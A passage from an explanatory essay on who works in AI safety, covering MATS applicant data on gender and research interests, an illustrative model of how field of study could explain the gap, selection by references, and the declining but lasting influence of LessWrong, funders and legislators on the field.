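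However, all these comparisons leave out women who never applied for a job in the field because they thought its researchers were asking the wrong questions. The differences within the field could therefore be smaller than those between its members and the people who stayed away.

### What applicants want to work on

MATS compared the research interests of 719 men and women who had applied to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes. Interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what goes on inside an AI model, skewed most strongly towards men. Interest in AI governance and in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together and avoid conflict, skewed most strongly towards women. MATS thought the interest in cooperative AI matched the AE Studio result on coexistence.

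MATS suggested that field of study might explain the pattern. Software engineering and physics are about 80% male and mathematics about 60%, while the humanities are about 60% female. To estimate how much this could explain, suppose 80% of applicants came from technical fields that were 80% male, and the rest from humanities fields that were 40% male. Men would then make up 72% of applicants, roughly their share in summer 2024. Suppose also that 60% of technical applicants and 20% of humanities applicants wanted to work on interpretability, regardless of sex.

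| | From technical fields | From the humanities | Interested in interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 89% | 11% | 56% |
| Women | 57% | 43% | 43% |

Field of study alone would produce a gap of 13 percentage points, even if men and women from the same field had identical interests. The proportions are invented, but they show that field could explain much of the difference between men and women. To find out whether it explains all of it, MATS would have to compare men and women with the same training. Cooperative AI is the topic most likely to show a remaining difference, because it relies heavily on game theory, which isn't usually a humanities subject.

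If people's professional fields explain the gap, hiring more female programmers would do little to change the topics AI safety covers, while hiring more political scientists of either sex would change them a lot.

The model also shows that the sex ratio alone might have little effect. If women's share of applicants rose from 28% to 50% and the new women resembled the present ones, interest in interpretability would fall only from 52% to 49%. Funders and employers can cause bigger changes for reasons unrelated to how many women apply for fellowships. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided and blamed it on Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. Google DeepMind later cut back some of its work on the subject.

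But a single researcher who points out a neglected problem can start a new line of work, even if nobody else in her cohort shares her interest. Her views would barely change the average in an opinion survey.

### Who gets selected

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* found that most fellows were keen to continue their existing research. A reader who worked in AI policy commented that the interests of a MATS cohort depend on the programme and how it selects people, and thought the finding reflected whom MATS had chosen more than which work was most needed.

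Selection by sex doesn't seem to be the cause. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers four rounds of applications up to summer 2026. Across all four, 194 of 2,376 men (8.2%) and 77 of 989 women (7.8%) met the standard that mentors set. The 0.4-point difference is far smaller than its margin of error of about 2 points. Among the men and women who applied, the share of women rose from 25.0% to 31.9% over the four rounds, so applicants are becoming less like LessWrong's readers in sex ratio.

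Selection by connections is more plausible. MATS (2026) found that a reference from an AI safety organisation was linked more strongly with selection than any other kind of reference. Having one was only modestly related to how mentors later rated a fellow's work, and other parts of the application already accounted for most of that relationship. MATS still recommended pointing such references out to reviewers. Applicants who already know people in the field are easier to vet, but relying on references also favours people who have learned to see the field's problems as their referees do. This could keep the field's opinions narrow even if half the applicants were women.

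### How much still depends on LessWrong

LessWrong's lopsided readership matters much less if the forum no longer influences AI safety. In late 2025, Transformer described it as the place where many alignment researchers gather and some publish their findings first. The article also criticises the field for relying on a small circle of funders, and discloses that the largest, Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's own main funder.

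LessWrong is also a way into the Alignment Forum, a more selective site for technical discussion. A job in alignment isn't enough to join, because new members need the trust of existing ones, which they can earn by posting good work on LessWrong. This requirement gives the forum's regulars some control over whose arguments other specialists read. It also discourages some academics, who have to win over strangers on a site that many of their colleagues distrust.

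An anonymous commenter with a clever objection can still change minds on LessWrong, but companies decide which papers they release and funders decide which research groups get money. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff examined papers before publication, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get through. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

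The field is also taking in people who didn't start out by reading the Sequences. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, called safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. Some newcomers will have read LessWrong, but many can now learn about alignment from a university course or a colleague.

Legislators have brought other concerns to AI safety. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, saw the community's influence in a US Senate plan for AI that included a section on guarding against risks, although the plan's emphasis on innovation got most of the attention. Tech Policy Press contrasts the idea of safety in the White House's blueprint for AI with that in SB 1047, a Californian bill about catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. Politicians can use the word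 "safety" for quite different programmes, and voters worried about jobs or discrimination have as much claim to it as LessWrong's readers.

Campaigners are trying to reach those voters. In 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that a technical community had warned about extinction before building a coalition with broad appeal. Such a coalition would probably argue about more than extinction, because people tend to join a campaign for their own reasons.

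LessWrong's older influence will take longer to fade, because a change in who reads the forum today would hardly affect people who learned its arguments ten or fifteen years ago. Such people now run research groups, advise governments and choose the next fellows. Ahmed and colleagues expect members who have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations to keep influencing the debate.
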